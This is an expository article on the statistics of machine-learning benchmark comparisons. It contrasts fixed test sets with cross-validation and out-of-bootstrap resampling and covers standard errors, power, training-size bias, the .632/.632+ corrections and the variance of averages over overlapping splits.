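# Resampling versus fixed test sets for detecting small improvements in machine-learning benchmarks

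## What a benchmark comparison measures and why small gains are hard to detect

A machine-learning benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare prediction methods. The dataset is usually split into training examples and test examples. Each method fits a model to the training examples, and its score is the model's accuracy (or another measure of success) on the held-out test examples. Researchers who propose a new method report the difference between its score and that of an older method. On heavily used benchmarks, this difference is often one percentage point of accuracy or less, which can come from the new method or from chance in which examples ended up in the test set.

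Benchmark comparisons commonly use one of two designs. In the first, every method and every paper uses one fixed test set, and each method may train only once. In the second, researchers split the data into training and test parts many times, refit and retest every method on each split, and average the results. Cross-validation is the general name for this. A related method, out-of-bootstrap testing, trains on a sample drawn with replacement from the dataset and tests on the examples that were not drawn. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) advised researchers to prefer re-drawn splits to fixed test sets because re-drawing makes smaller improvements detectable. Judging that advice requires knowing what a comparison estimates and how large a gap must be before chance is no longer a good explanation.

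### Trained models and learning algorithms

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) treats choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm as separate statistical questions. In its first example, a company trains a classifier for blood cells and sells it inside an instrument, so it needs to know which of the available classifiers will make the fewest mistakes on future cells. In its second, a company sells an email program with a junk-mail filter that goes on learning from each user's messages, so it has to choose a learning algorithm without seeing the classifiers that the algorithm will produce.

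From here on, a trained model is one fixed predictor produced by a single run. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a trained model, including tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) also count early stopping and checkpoint choice as part of the algorithm, provided these steps use only training data.

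Write f for a trained model and ℓ(f(x), y) for its loss on an example x whose correct answer is y. In classification the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its average loss over new examples from the same source:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

With this loss the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Now write A(S, ξ) for the model that learning algorithm A produces from a training set S and a set of random choices ξ. The risk of the algorithm at training size n is the average of R over all the training sets of n examples that might have turned up, and over the random choices:

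Rₙ(A) = E[ R(A(S, ξ)) ], where S has n examples

The choice between two trained models depends on the sign and size of R(f_A) − R(f_B), while the choice between two learning algorithms depends on those of Rₙ(A) − Rₙ(B). The number of training examples, n, matters because an algorithm that does better with a thousand examples may do worse with a million.

Researchers often treat the performance of one fitted model as the performance of the algorithm that produced it. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) gives the example of a paper stating that logistic regression performs well on some problem, with a score for one fitted model as the evidence. Luo and Barber also point out that an analyst about to deploy a model cares about that model, whereas a researcher who proposes a method and demonstrates it on a real dataset is implicitly claiming that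 the algorithm will do better on other data as well. Two algorithms with identical average risk can easily produce models of different quality from any one training set. A careful comparison of those two models would correctly find a difference between them, but it would be misleading as evidence about the algorithms.

### Where the luck comes from

Several things can change the score of a method while the method itself stays the same.

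- The test examples are a finite sample. One model may beat another on the items that happen to be in the test set even though the two have equal risk. This is evaluation noise.
- The training examples are a sample as well. Adding or deleting a few of them can change the resulting model a good deal, which the statistician Leo Breiman called instability and which is a serious problem for decision trees.
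- Neural networks start from random weights, and a different initialisation leads to a different model.
- Training visits the examples in a random order. It often involves other random steps too, such as altering the training images or switching off parts of the network at random.
- Tuning depends on a random or arbitrary search. Even a grid search, which has no random element, depends on somebody's choice of range and step.

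Dietterich also lists random mislabelling, which sets a minimum error rate for every method. Bouthillier and colleagues found in their deep-learning experiments that data sampling changed scores more than initialisation did.

Only the test examples matter when comparing trained models, because everything else on the list is fixed once the models exist, but the whole list matters when comparing learning algorithms. Eve and colleagues write the variance of a single score as the sum of evaluation noise and training instability, which is the variation in true risk from one trained model to the next.

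Many deep-learning researchers deal with randomness by training several times on the same split with different random seeds and averaging the results. This reduces the noise from initialisation and data order. But some test sets are easier than others for any model trained on that split, so part of the evaluation noise is common to every run, and Eve and colleagues show that further runs do not reduce it. If the algorithm has no internal randomness, further runs on the same split add no information.

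### A worked example with 2,000 test items

Suppose a test set has 2,000 independent items and a model answers 90% of them correctly. The number of correct answers varies like the number of heads in 2,000 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the score is the typical distance between the observed accuracy and the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as √(p(1 − p)/m) for accuracy p and m items. In this example it is √(0.09/2000) = 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.7% to 91.3%. If a second model of similar accuracy were scored on a different test of the same length, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be √2 times as large, or 0.95 points.

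The formula assumes that items are independent. When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, it can give a standard error that is far too small. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller measured a standard error three times larger than the formula's.

Now give both models the same 2,000 items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation is gone. In symbols, the variance of a difference is

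Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive whenever the two models tend to find the same items easy and the same items hard.

When answers are scored right or wrong, items that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out of the difference in accuracy. If exactly one model is right on a share d of the m items, the standard error of the paired difference is very nearly √(d/m). With d = 4% and m = 2000, the standard error is √(0.04/2000) = 0.0045, or 0.45 points, less than half the figure for separate tests.

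If only one of the two models is right on 4 per cent of 2,000 items, that is 80 items. A half-point lead for model A means that A alone is right on 45 of them and B alone on 35. If the models were equally good, each of the 80 items would be like a fair coin toss, and 80 tosses would give a split at least this uneven about three times in ten. McNemar's test is the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. The version Dietterich describes subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides by the total, which here gives (10 − 1)²/80 = 1.01. This is well below the threshold of 3.84. To reach the threshold, the split would have to be at least 50 to 30, a lead of a full point of accuracy.

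That threshold comes from the chosen false-positive rate, the chance of finding a difference where none exists, which is conventionally 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, use the customary minimum of 80%. The smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a design has 80% power to detect.

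At a 5% false-positive rate, a test detects a difference only if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true one, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors is detected only half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.80 standard errors, or about 1.25 points here.

Turning the formula round gives the number of items that a gap δ requires:

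m = 2.80² × d / δ²

Detecting a gap of half a percentage point takes 7.84 × 0.04 / 0.005², or about 12,500 test items. The gap is squared in this formula, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items.

With 2,000 items, a true half-point gain reaches significance about one time in five. The observed gap must be at least 0.9 points to be significant, so in those cases the published figure overstates the gain by three quarters or more. Card and colleagues simulated a similar case with 500 items, a true gain of 2 points, and models that differ on 10% of items. Power was about 25%, and the significant results exaggerated the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

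The 4% figure is a generous assumption. Card and colleagues fitted a regression to the predictions of ten strong models on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks. It implies that two models with 90% accuracy differ on 6 or 7% of items. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of one model's score. At 90% accuracy, that means two models differ on about 9% of items. The 4% figure suits closely related models, such as a method and a slight modification of it.

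| Items on which exactly one model is right | Typical case at 90% accuracy | Smallest detectable difference, 2,000 items | Items needed to detect 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | close relatives | 1.25 points | 12,500 |
| 6.5% | strong GLUE models (Card and colleagues) | 1.6 points | 20,000 |
| 9% | pairs of language models (Wang) | 1.9 points | 28,000 |
| 18% | unrelated errors, or separate test sets | 2.7 points | 56,000 |

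Image classifiers also make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 62%. Testing both models on the same images therefore helps about as much as having 2.5 times as many images, and a half-point gap between two typical models is just about detectable with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

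Few benchmarks are that large. For the accuracy tasks in GLUE, Card and colleagues set the smallest detectable difference against the best model of May 2020 beside the average gain that researchers had claimed:

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
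| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed gain is far below the smallest gain the test set can detect. Many of those gains were over baselines weaker than the best model, so later gains are likely to be smaller still. Test set size is not the only factor. SST-2 has barely more items than MRPC, but the smallest gain it can detect is much lower because the best model there was already at 97.2%, which left little room for disagreement.

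*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined the classification papers of a leading 2023 conference and found a median claimed gain of one point of accuracy on a median test set of 500 images. Only 13% of the papers backed their claims with a significance test. In 86% of the papers, the estimated probability that the new method was no better than its rival exceeded 5%. This calculation depends on how often the two models agree, which the papers did not publish, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it from other data. Their conclusion held across the plausible range of agreement. They estimated that supporting a one-point gain takes a test set at least eight times the median, or about 4,000 images. A test set of that size makes an observed one-point gain unlikely to be chance, but detecting a true one-point gain with 80% power would take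 more images.

### One test set or many splits

A larger test set makes the estimate of the gap more precise. It also lets a significance test detect smaller gaps, because the standard error is easy to calculate when the items are independent. Averaging over many re-drawn splits may well give an estimate closer to the truth than a single score, but the scores being averaged come from overlapping sets of examples, so a test that treats them as independent will understate the uncertainty. Evidence that resampling makes the estimate more precise therefore doesn't show that the significance test is valid.

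One argument for a fixed test set is fairness, since every method is tested on the same examples across papers and years. When researchers publish item-level predictions, others can later make paired comparisons. Each method also needs to be trained only once. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) note in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that when data are plentiful, the ordinary variance formula applies to a trained model's error on held-out examples, which makes the test trustworthy. The test also directly addresses how well the trained model would perform in deployment. A whole field may tune its methods to one test set over the years, but Mania and colleagues argue that the similarity of competing models limits the damage. On this view, the remedy for an undetectable half-point gain is more test items.

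Those who favour re-drawing splits reply that a fixed test set is itself an arbitrary sample, and that methods should be compared on the distribution it came from. Most methods papers make claims about learning algorithms, and a single training set cannot show how much an algorithm's results vary from one training set to another. Dietterich makes this objection to McNemar's test, and Bengio and Grandvalet make it to held-out test sets generally. Re-drawing varies both the training and test examples, and it eventually uses every example for testing. If the scores from k splits were independent, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √k, but the splits overlap, so the actual reduction has to be measured. Small datasets are a practical reason to re-draw splits. Eve and colleagues report that more than half of the most heavily used datasets on OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than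 1,000 examples. Holding out a fifth of 1,000 leaves 200 test items and a smallest detectable difference of about 4 points, even between closely related models. Where labels come from pathologists or lawyers, collecting another 12,500 is impractical.

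## How cross-validation and out-of-bootstrap splitting work, and the bias they carry

A researcher with 1,000 labelled examples and no separate test set must hold some of them out for testing. Splitting schemes differ in how many examples each model trains on, how many it is tested on, and how many models the researcher must fit. In every scheme, the methods being compared should train and test on the same splits so that their scores can be paired.

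### Five ways to split one dataset

A single hold-out needs one fit per method:

1. Shuffle the examples and set a share aside for testing. A third is a common share, as Kohavi (1995) notes in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*.
2. Run each learning algorithm, tuning included, on the remaining examples.
3. Score the resulting models on the test part.

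If everyone uses the same split into training and test data, the test part is a fixed test set. The tutorial *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) advises against this design for small datasets.

K-fold cross-validation uses every example for testing exactly once:

1. Shuffle the examples and cut them into K equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside, run each algorithm on the other K − 1 folds, and score the models on the fold set aside.
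3. Do the same for every other fold.
4. Average the K scores.

With 1,000 examples and K = 10, each model is trained on 900 examples and tested on the other 100. Setting K equal to the number of examples gives leave-one-out cross-validation, which means training 1,000 models here.

Repeated K-fold averages out the luck of one particular shuffle:

1. Run K-fold cross-validation.
2. Reshuffle, cut new folds and run it again, R times in all.
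3. Average the R × K scores.

Repeated random splits drop the requirement that the test parts be disjoint:

1. Choose the size of the test part, say 100 examples.
2. Draw that many examples at random for testing, run each algorithm on the other 900, and score the models.
3. Return all the examples to the pool and repeat with a fresh draw, J times in all.
4. Average the J scores.

After 50 such splits, an example has been in a test part five times on average, but about five of the 1,000 examples have never been in a test part.

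Out-of-bootstrap testing draws the training set with replacement:

1. Draw an example at random, record it, put it back, and continue until there are 1,000 draws. These draws, copies included, form the training set.
2. Collect the examples that the draws missed. They form the test set.
3. Run each algorithm on the training set and score the models on the test set.
4. Repeat B times and average the scores.

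Any of these schemes can be stratified, meaning that every part has the same class proportions. Kohavi shows why this can matter using a dataset of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. A trivial method that always predicts the most common species in its training set should be right a third of the time. Over 500 random hold-outs it scored 21.68%, because a species that is overrepresented in the training part is underrepresented in the test part. Leave-one-out gave 0%, because removing one flower leaves its species with one fewer flower than the others, so the method always predicts one of the other two.

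### Where the 63.2% comes from

The chance that a single draw from n examples misses a particular example is 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss it is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻¹ = 0.368

When 1,000 examples are drawn with replacement from a set of 1,000, each example has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3677 of being left out. On average, 368 examples are left for testing and the training set contains 632 distinct examples. Both counts have a standard deviation of about 10 across bootstrap samples. Of the 632, about 368 occur once, 184 twice, 61 three times and 19 more often.

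### From Efron's bootstrap to comparisons of algorithms

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979. It draws new datasets from the original one, treating the original as a stand-in for the population it came from. In 1983 he applied it to error rates. A model trained on a bootstrap sample has already seen about 63% of the original examples, so testing it on all of them underestimates its error. The remedy is to test it only on the examples it missed. *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (Efron and Tibshirani, 1997) calls one version of this the leave-one-out bootstrap. For each example, it averages the errors of the models that did not train on that example, and then it averages over examples. Efron's 1983 version took a single average over all the models' errors on their missed examples, and it gave nearly the same results in the 1997 paper's simulations.

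Breiman used the same left-out examples in bagging, his 1996 method of training many models on bootstrap samples and combining their predictions by vote. Any given example is missing from the training samples of about 37% of the models, so a vote among only those models gives a fair prediction for it. The error of these predictions is the out-of-bag estimate, which requires no extra training. It measures the error of the voting ensemble, whereas out-of-bootstrap testing scores each model separately.

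Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments*, used the scheme to compare learning algorithms. Each bootstrap sample represents a training set that could have been drawn. Every algorithm is tuned and trained afresh on each of the same B samples, and its scores on the examples left out of each sample form a distribution. Standard paired tests can then compare the distributions. Hothorn and colleagues preferred permutation tests, which randomly swap the algorithms' names within each sample to find how large a gap chance alone produces.

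Hothorn and colleagues acknowledge that this test is limited to performance on resamples of one dataset. The bootstrap samples are independent draws from the dataset, but the dataset is itself one draw from the population. Because the researcher can make B as large as the computer allows, the test can also find very small differences significant, so they recommend judging the size of a difference as well.

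Bouthillier and colleagues adopted out-of-bootstrap testing for their deep-learning experiments because it lets a researcher run 30 repetitions or 300 without changing the training size. In K-fold cross-validation, the number of folds determines both the number of scores and the training size, so five folds mean training on 80% of the data and twenty folds mean 95%. This is a good argument against plain K-fold, but repeated random splits also allow any number of repetitions at a fixed training size, and they can train on 90% of the examples without duplicates. Bouthillier and colleagues also argue that cross-validation understates variance because its splits are correlated, but bootstrap samples from one dataset overlap too.

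### Training-size bias

Researchers usually want to know an algorithm's risk when it trains on all n available examples. Every scheme that takes test examples from the dataset measures the risk at some smaller training size n′. The difference, Rₙ′(A) − Rₙ(A), is the training-size bias. It is positive for any algorithm that improves with more data, and it is larger when the learning curve, the plot of error against training size, is still falling steeply.

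If a method's error rate after training on n examples is 8% + 2,000%/n, it is 10% at 1,000 examples. On a dataset of that size, ten-fold cross-validation trains on 900 examples at a time and gives 10.2%, while five-fold trains on 800 and gives 10.5%. Efron and Tibshirani report that the out-of-bootstrap error agrees closely with the error from training on half the data, which here is 12%. This is higher than the 11.2% that the formula gives for the roughly 632 distinct examples in a bootstrap sample.

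A bootstrap sample of 1,000 examples contains about 632 distinct ones, but it is equivalent to only about 500 fresh examples because the copies give some examples more weight than others without adding information. Its average, for instance, estimates the population mean with about twice the variance of the original sample's average, the same variance as an average of 500 fresh examples. By this measure, the bias of out-of-bootstrap testing is about four times that of five-fold cross-validation and nine times that of ten-fold.

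Kohavi measured the bias of cross-validation on real data in 1995, with over half a million runs of C4.5, which builds decision trees, and Naive Bayes, a probabilistic classifier. He chose six datasets whose learning curves were still rising at 100 examples, and added one with random labels. To get a reference value, he drew 500 training sets of the chosen size from each dataset and tested on all the remaining examples. Two-fold and five-fold cross-validation clearly underestimated accuracy where the learning curve was steep. The estimates were reasonably accurate with ten folds and almost unbiased with twenty. Stratification reduced the underestimate. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, it raised the estimated accuracy by 2.8 points with two folds and 1.9 points with five. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models, even when computing power allows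 more folds.

These figures come from datasets picked for their steep learning curves. Efron and Tibshirani likewise chose training sizes where the curve is steep, because the bias is barely visible once the curve flattens. On a benchmark with a flatter curve, the bias would be smaller, though it could still matter when the gain being measured is half a point.

Larger training parts reduce the bias but leave fewer examples for each test. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, choose the test size that minimises the sum of the expected loss and a bound on its variance. For squared error, the bound is proportional to the irreducible noise in the data and falls as the test part grows, so noisier data call for larger test parts and fewer folds. The noise level is usually unknown, so they recommend checking how the best number of folds changes with the assumed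 level.

### The .632 and .632+ corrections

Efron's 1983 correction mixes the out-of-bootstrap error, which is too high, with the training error, which is too low. The training error, E_train, is the error of a model fitted to the whole dataset and scored on that same dataset. With E_oob for the out-of-bootstrap error, the .632 estimate is

E(.632) = 0.368 × E_train + 0.632 × E_oob

The weights come from an argument about distance. A test example that coincides with a training example lies at distance zero, where the error is the training error. Suppose that error then rises in a straight line with distance from the nearest training example. A bootstrap sample contains only 63.2% as many distinct examples as the dataset, so the examples it missed lie about 1/0.632 times as far from their nearest training example as new data would from the full dataset. The excess over the training error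 is too large by the same factor:

E_oob − E_train = (E − E_train) / 0.632

Solving for the true error E gives the formula.

The straight line is a poor description of a model that fits its training data perfectly. One-nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the closest training example, has a training error of zero. If the labels are coin tosses, its true error is 50% and its out-of-bootstrap error is also 50% on average, but the .632 estimate is 0.632 × 50% = 31.6%. Kohavi describes the same failure as an estimated accuracy of 68.4% when the true accuracy is 50%. He adds that attaching a lookup table of the training data to any algorithm can push the estimate up or down at will.

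Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ rule moves weight towards the out-of-bootstrap error when a model overfits. It uses the no-information error rate γ, which is the error the model would have if labels and inputs were unrelated. With two classes, if a share p of the labels and a share q of the predictions are 1, then γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The remaining steps are

R = (E_oob − E_train) / (γ − E_train)

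w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 R)

E(.632+) = (1 − w) × E_train + w × E_oob

The relative overfitting rate R is 0 when the out-of-bootstrap error E_oob equals the training error and 1 when E_oob reaches the no-information rate γ. As R rises from 0 to 1, the weight w rises from 0.632 to 1. The rule caps E_oob at γ and keeps R between 0 and 1. It replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off at γ, and Efron and Tibshirani describe the reasoning behind it as rough.

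They tested the estimates in 24 experiments with very small training sets, mostly of 14 to 100 examples. The table gives their results for one-nearest-neighbour classification with 20 training examples, once with two overlapping classes and once with labels unrelated to the inputs. The typical miss is the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the fitted model's true error.

| Estimate | Overlapping classes: average (truth 41.8%) | Typical miss (points) | Random labels: average (truth 50%) | Typical miss (points) |
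|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bootstrap, uncorrected | 42.4% | 9.5 | 50.7% | 9.7 |
| .632 | 26.8% | 16.2 | 32.0% | 19.0 |
| .632+ | 38.0% | 9.9 | 43.9% | 9.2 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 41.9% | 12.3 | 51.3% | 13.6 |

The .632+ rule corrects most of this bias, but its error estimate is still too low on random labels because the cap can only lower the estimate. Across all 24 experiments, its typical estimation error was a median of 78% of that of leave-one-out cross-validation. Part of this advantage comes from the cap, which helps most in the seven experiments where there was nothing to learn.

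*Estimating classification error rate* (Kim, 2009) compared repeated ten-fold cross-validation, repeated one-third hold-outs and .632+, using about the same amount of computation for each. Repeated ten-fold cross-validation did better for classifiers that adapt closely to the training sample, and .632+ was biased for large samples as well as small ones. Earlier, *Estimating the Accuracy of Learned Concepts* (Bailey and Elkan, 1993) found the original .632 less variable than cross-validation but systematically biased for FOIL, a program that learns logical rules.

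The corrections can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose A fits its training data perfectly and gets 20% of out-of-bootstrap examples wrong, while B gets 10% of its training data and 18% of the out-of-bootstrap examples wrong. B leads by two points on out-of-bootstrap error, but the .632 formula puts A ahead, with 12.6% to B's 15.1%. With two balanced classes, .632+ also puts A ahead, with 14.8% to 15.5%. Both rules use the gap between training error and out-of-bootstrap error as evidence of how much a method would gain from more data, so a method that memorises its training set gets a large reduction in its estimated error whether or not more data would help it. Hothorn and colleagues compared algorithms on uncorrected scores, as did Bouthillier and colleagues.

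### When the bias cancels and when it reverses a result

For choosing between methods, Kohavi is willing to accept some bias in return for lower variance, on the assumption that the bias affects all methods alike. If A and B both look two points worse than they are, the difference between them is still right. The bias of the difference is

[Rₙ′(A) − Rₙ(A)] − [Rₙ′(B) − Rₙ(B)]

This is zero when the two learning curves fall by the same amount between n′ and n. That is a reasonable expectation when comparing a method with a slight modification of it, but much less so when one method is more flexible than the other, because flexible methods tend to gain more from extra data.

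Let A be the method from the earlier example, with error 8% + 2,000%/n, and let B have error 9.5% + 1,000%/n. At 1,000 examples A has a true lead of half a point. The curves cross at 667 examples, and below that B is better.

| Scheme, with 1,000 examples | Effective training size | Error of A | Error of B | Lead of A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 1,000 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 0.5 |
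| Ten-fold | 900 | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 |
| Five-fold | 800 | 10.5% | 10.75% | 0.25 |
| Hold out a third | 667 | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0 |
| Out-of-bootstrap | about 500 | 12.0% | 11.5% | −0.5 |

More repetitions cannot correct this. Out-of-bootstrap testing correctly ranks B higher at the smaller size, and repeating it only estimates B's lead at that size more precisely.

A model's accuracy can even fall as its training set grows. On the vehicle dataset, Naive Bayes lost more than four points of accuracy as Kohavi gave it more examples. A resampling scheme with small training sets would overestimate its accuracy and underestimate the accuracy of a competing model that improves with more data. The ranking of neural networks can also change with training set size.

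Crossing curves also help to explain a simulation in which Hothorn and colleagues compared a fixed test set with out-of-bootstrap testing. They generated data from y = 2x + cx² + noise, with x between 0 and 5, and compared a regression on x alone with one on x and x². Leaving out the x² term adds about 7.8c² to the squared error at any training size, while estimating it adds about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. With 150 training examples, the quadratic model is therefore better only if c exceeds about 0.03.

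The table shows how often the quadratic model was significantly better in a one-sided 5% test, over 5,000 simulated datasets. The near-ideal column uses fresh training sets from the true source and 2,000 test examples. The fixed-test column uses models trained on bootstrap samples of 150 examples and all tested on the same separate set of 150.

| c | Better model at n = 150 | Near-ideal | Fixed test set, 150 + 150 | Out-of-bootstrap, 150 | Out-of-bootstrap, all 300 pooled |
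|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 0% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.02 | linear | 2.9% | 18.6% | 11.4% | 17.4% |
| 0.04 | quadratic | 83.5% | 45.1% | 29.7% | 49.9% |
| 0.06 | quadratic | 99.7% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 84.0% |
| 0.10 | quadratic | 100% | 91.2% | 92.5% | 99.7% |

At c = 0.04, the two models' learning curves cross at about 80 examples. Bootstrap samples from 150 examples behave like training sets of about 75, where the models perform about equally, so the low detection rate of 29.7% is partly due to training-size bias. Pooling all 300 examples brings the effective size back to about 150, and detection improves.

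Hothorn and colleagues concluded that setting a test sample aside is unwise, and suggested that competition organisers publish a sequence of bootstrap samples instead. The pooled design detects the better model more often for the larger values of c. But their fixed-test design also trained on bootstrap samples, so it had the same training-size bias as out-of-bootstrap testing on 150 examples. Someone with a real fixed test set would train on all 150. In the row for c = 0.02, every practical design also favours the wrong model in more than 5% of datasets. The tests keep to their false-positive rate for the dataset they resample, which may happen to favour the wrong model.

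### Copies on both sides of an inner split

Most learning algorithms need a validation set for tuning. If this set comes from randomly dividing the bootstrap sample again, copies of the same example can end up in both the training and validation rows. With 800 training rows and 200 validation rows, each validation row has a 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 55%, chance of having a copy among the training rows.

More than half of the validation rows then have a copy in the training data, so a model can get them right by memorising. On coin-toss labels, one-nearest-neighbour would score about 78% on validation, because it is right on the 55% of rows with a copy and on half of the rest. Tuning will therefore tend to choose settings that memorise, such as a single neighbour or an unpruned tree. The examples left out of the bootstrap sample have no copies in the training data, so the final test score is not inflated.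 However, the algorithm is badly tuned when it is tested, which hurts flexible methods most because they can memorise more. If a researcher also takes the final test part from the bootstrap sample, the reported score itself is too high.

When Hothorn and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation inside each bootstrap sample, they removed from each validation fold every example that also occurred in the training folds. Another way to prevent this overlap is to divide the distinct examples first and sample with replacement only within each part. Bouthillier and colleagues pooled the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, and drew training, validation and test sets with replacement, ensuring that no image appeared in more than one set.

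## What statistical theory says about averaging over overlapping splits

Averaging the scores from K re-drawn splits reduces the variance by less than the factor of K that independent scores would give, because the splits overlap. The overlap also makes it hard to estimate the average's uncertainty from the scores.

### How much averaging reduces the variance

Let V be the variance of the score from one split. It measures how much the score would vary if the researcher collected a new dataset of the same size and split it afresh. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two splits of the same dataset. In a comparison of two methods, the "score" of a split is the paired difference between them. The variance of a sum of K scores consists of K variances, each equal to V, and K(K − 1) covariances, each equal to ρV. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

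Var(average) = V × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

If each split's estimate has variance V and any two estimates have correlation ρ, the average over k splits has variance ρV + (1 − ρ)V/k. Adding splits shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance cannot fall below ρV. The correlation cannot be negative, because the average of enough splits would then have a negative variance.

Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, analyse this variance for repeated random splits. They compare the splits to draws from a hat that contains the scores of every possible split of the dataset. More draws give a more precise estimate of the average score in the hat. Another dataset from the same source would fill the hat with different scores. The variance floor is the variance of the hat's average across such datasets, which more splits of the same dataset cannot reduce.

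The correlation ρ is usually unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by treating the loss on an example as if it depended only on the example and not on the training set. Two scores are then correlated only because their test parts share examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each split tests on 200 of them, and σ² is the variance of the loss difference on one example.

1. One score is an average over 200 examples, so its variance is σ²/200.
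2. Two random test parts of 200 have 40 examples in common on average. Each common example adds σ²/200² to the covariance, which comes to 40σ²/40,000, or σ²/1,000.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, 200/1,000 = 0.2.

In general, ρ equals the test fraction, the share of the dataset in each test part. The table gives the result for a test fraction of 20%. Its last column continues the earlier example of two closely related methods that disagree on 4% of items, and optimistically assumes that the researcher knows the standard error exactly.

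| Random splits | Variance, relative to one split | Standard error, relative to one split | Smallest detectable difference, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 2.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.8 points |

Averaging over five splits achieves 80% of the possible reduction in variance, and averaging over ten achieves 90%. Eve and colleagues note that, by this approximation, the variance is within a factor of two of the floor once the number of splits reaches one over the test fraction. Their own measurements, covered in a later section, showed larger gains from further splits.

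At the floor, the variance is σ²/1,000, the same as from testing a single pair of models on 1,000 fresh examples. Resampling therefore uses the whole dataset as a test set, which is much larger than 200 items but still far short of the 12,500 needed to detect a half-point gain.

The approximation suits algorithms that produce nearly the same model from different training sets. Nadeau and Bengio expect this of parametric models that are simple for the amount of data, and suggest that support vector machines, which separate classes with a wide margin, may also qualify. They do not expect it of decision trees or nearest-neighbour methods that use few neighbours. For those algorithms, the true correlation may differ from the test fraction, and the size of the difference cannot be determined from the data.

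### Why disjoint folds reach the floor sooner

With five random splits that each hold out 20% of the examples for testing, on average 33% of the examples are never tested and 26% are tested more than once. The average score therefore gives some examples too much weight and others none. Five-fold cross-validation tests each example exactly once. If the loss depends only on the example, the average loss after five fits has a variance of σ²/1,000, the lowest possible with 1,000 examples. Five random splits give 1.8 times that variance, and 40 random splits give 1.1 times.

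Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, proved a large-sample version of this result. Writing h for the test fraction and n for the size of the dataset, they found that the variance approaches σ²/n times a factor that depends on the scheme:

- 1/h for a single hold-out
- 1 + (1 − h)/(Kh) for K random splits
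- 1 for K-fold cross-validation

Dividing the second factor by the first gives h + (1 − h)/K, which is Nadeau and Bengio's formula with the correlation equal to the test fraction. They assumed this correlation for convenience, but it becomes accurate as n grows, because the choice of training set then has a smaller effect than the choice of test examples. The proof requires a bounded loss and an algorithm that ignores the order of its training examples. The effect of swapping one training example must also shrink quickly as n grows, and the trained models must converge to one fixed prediction rule faster than 1/√n. A benchmark with 1,000 examples and a flexible model may be far from that limit.

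The same theorem covers the case where two methods use different splits. The next table applies it to two methods with 90% accuracy that disagree on 4% of 1,000 examples.

| Scheme, 20% test parts | Standard error of the difference, same splits for both methods | Standard error, separately drawn splits |
|---|---|---|
| Single hold-out | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Five random splits | 0.85 points | 1.4 points |
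| Five-fold | 0.63 points | 0.63 points |

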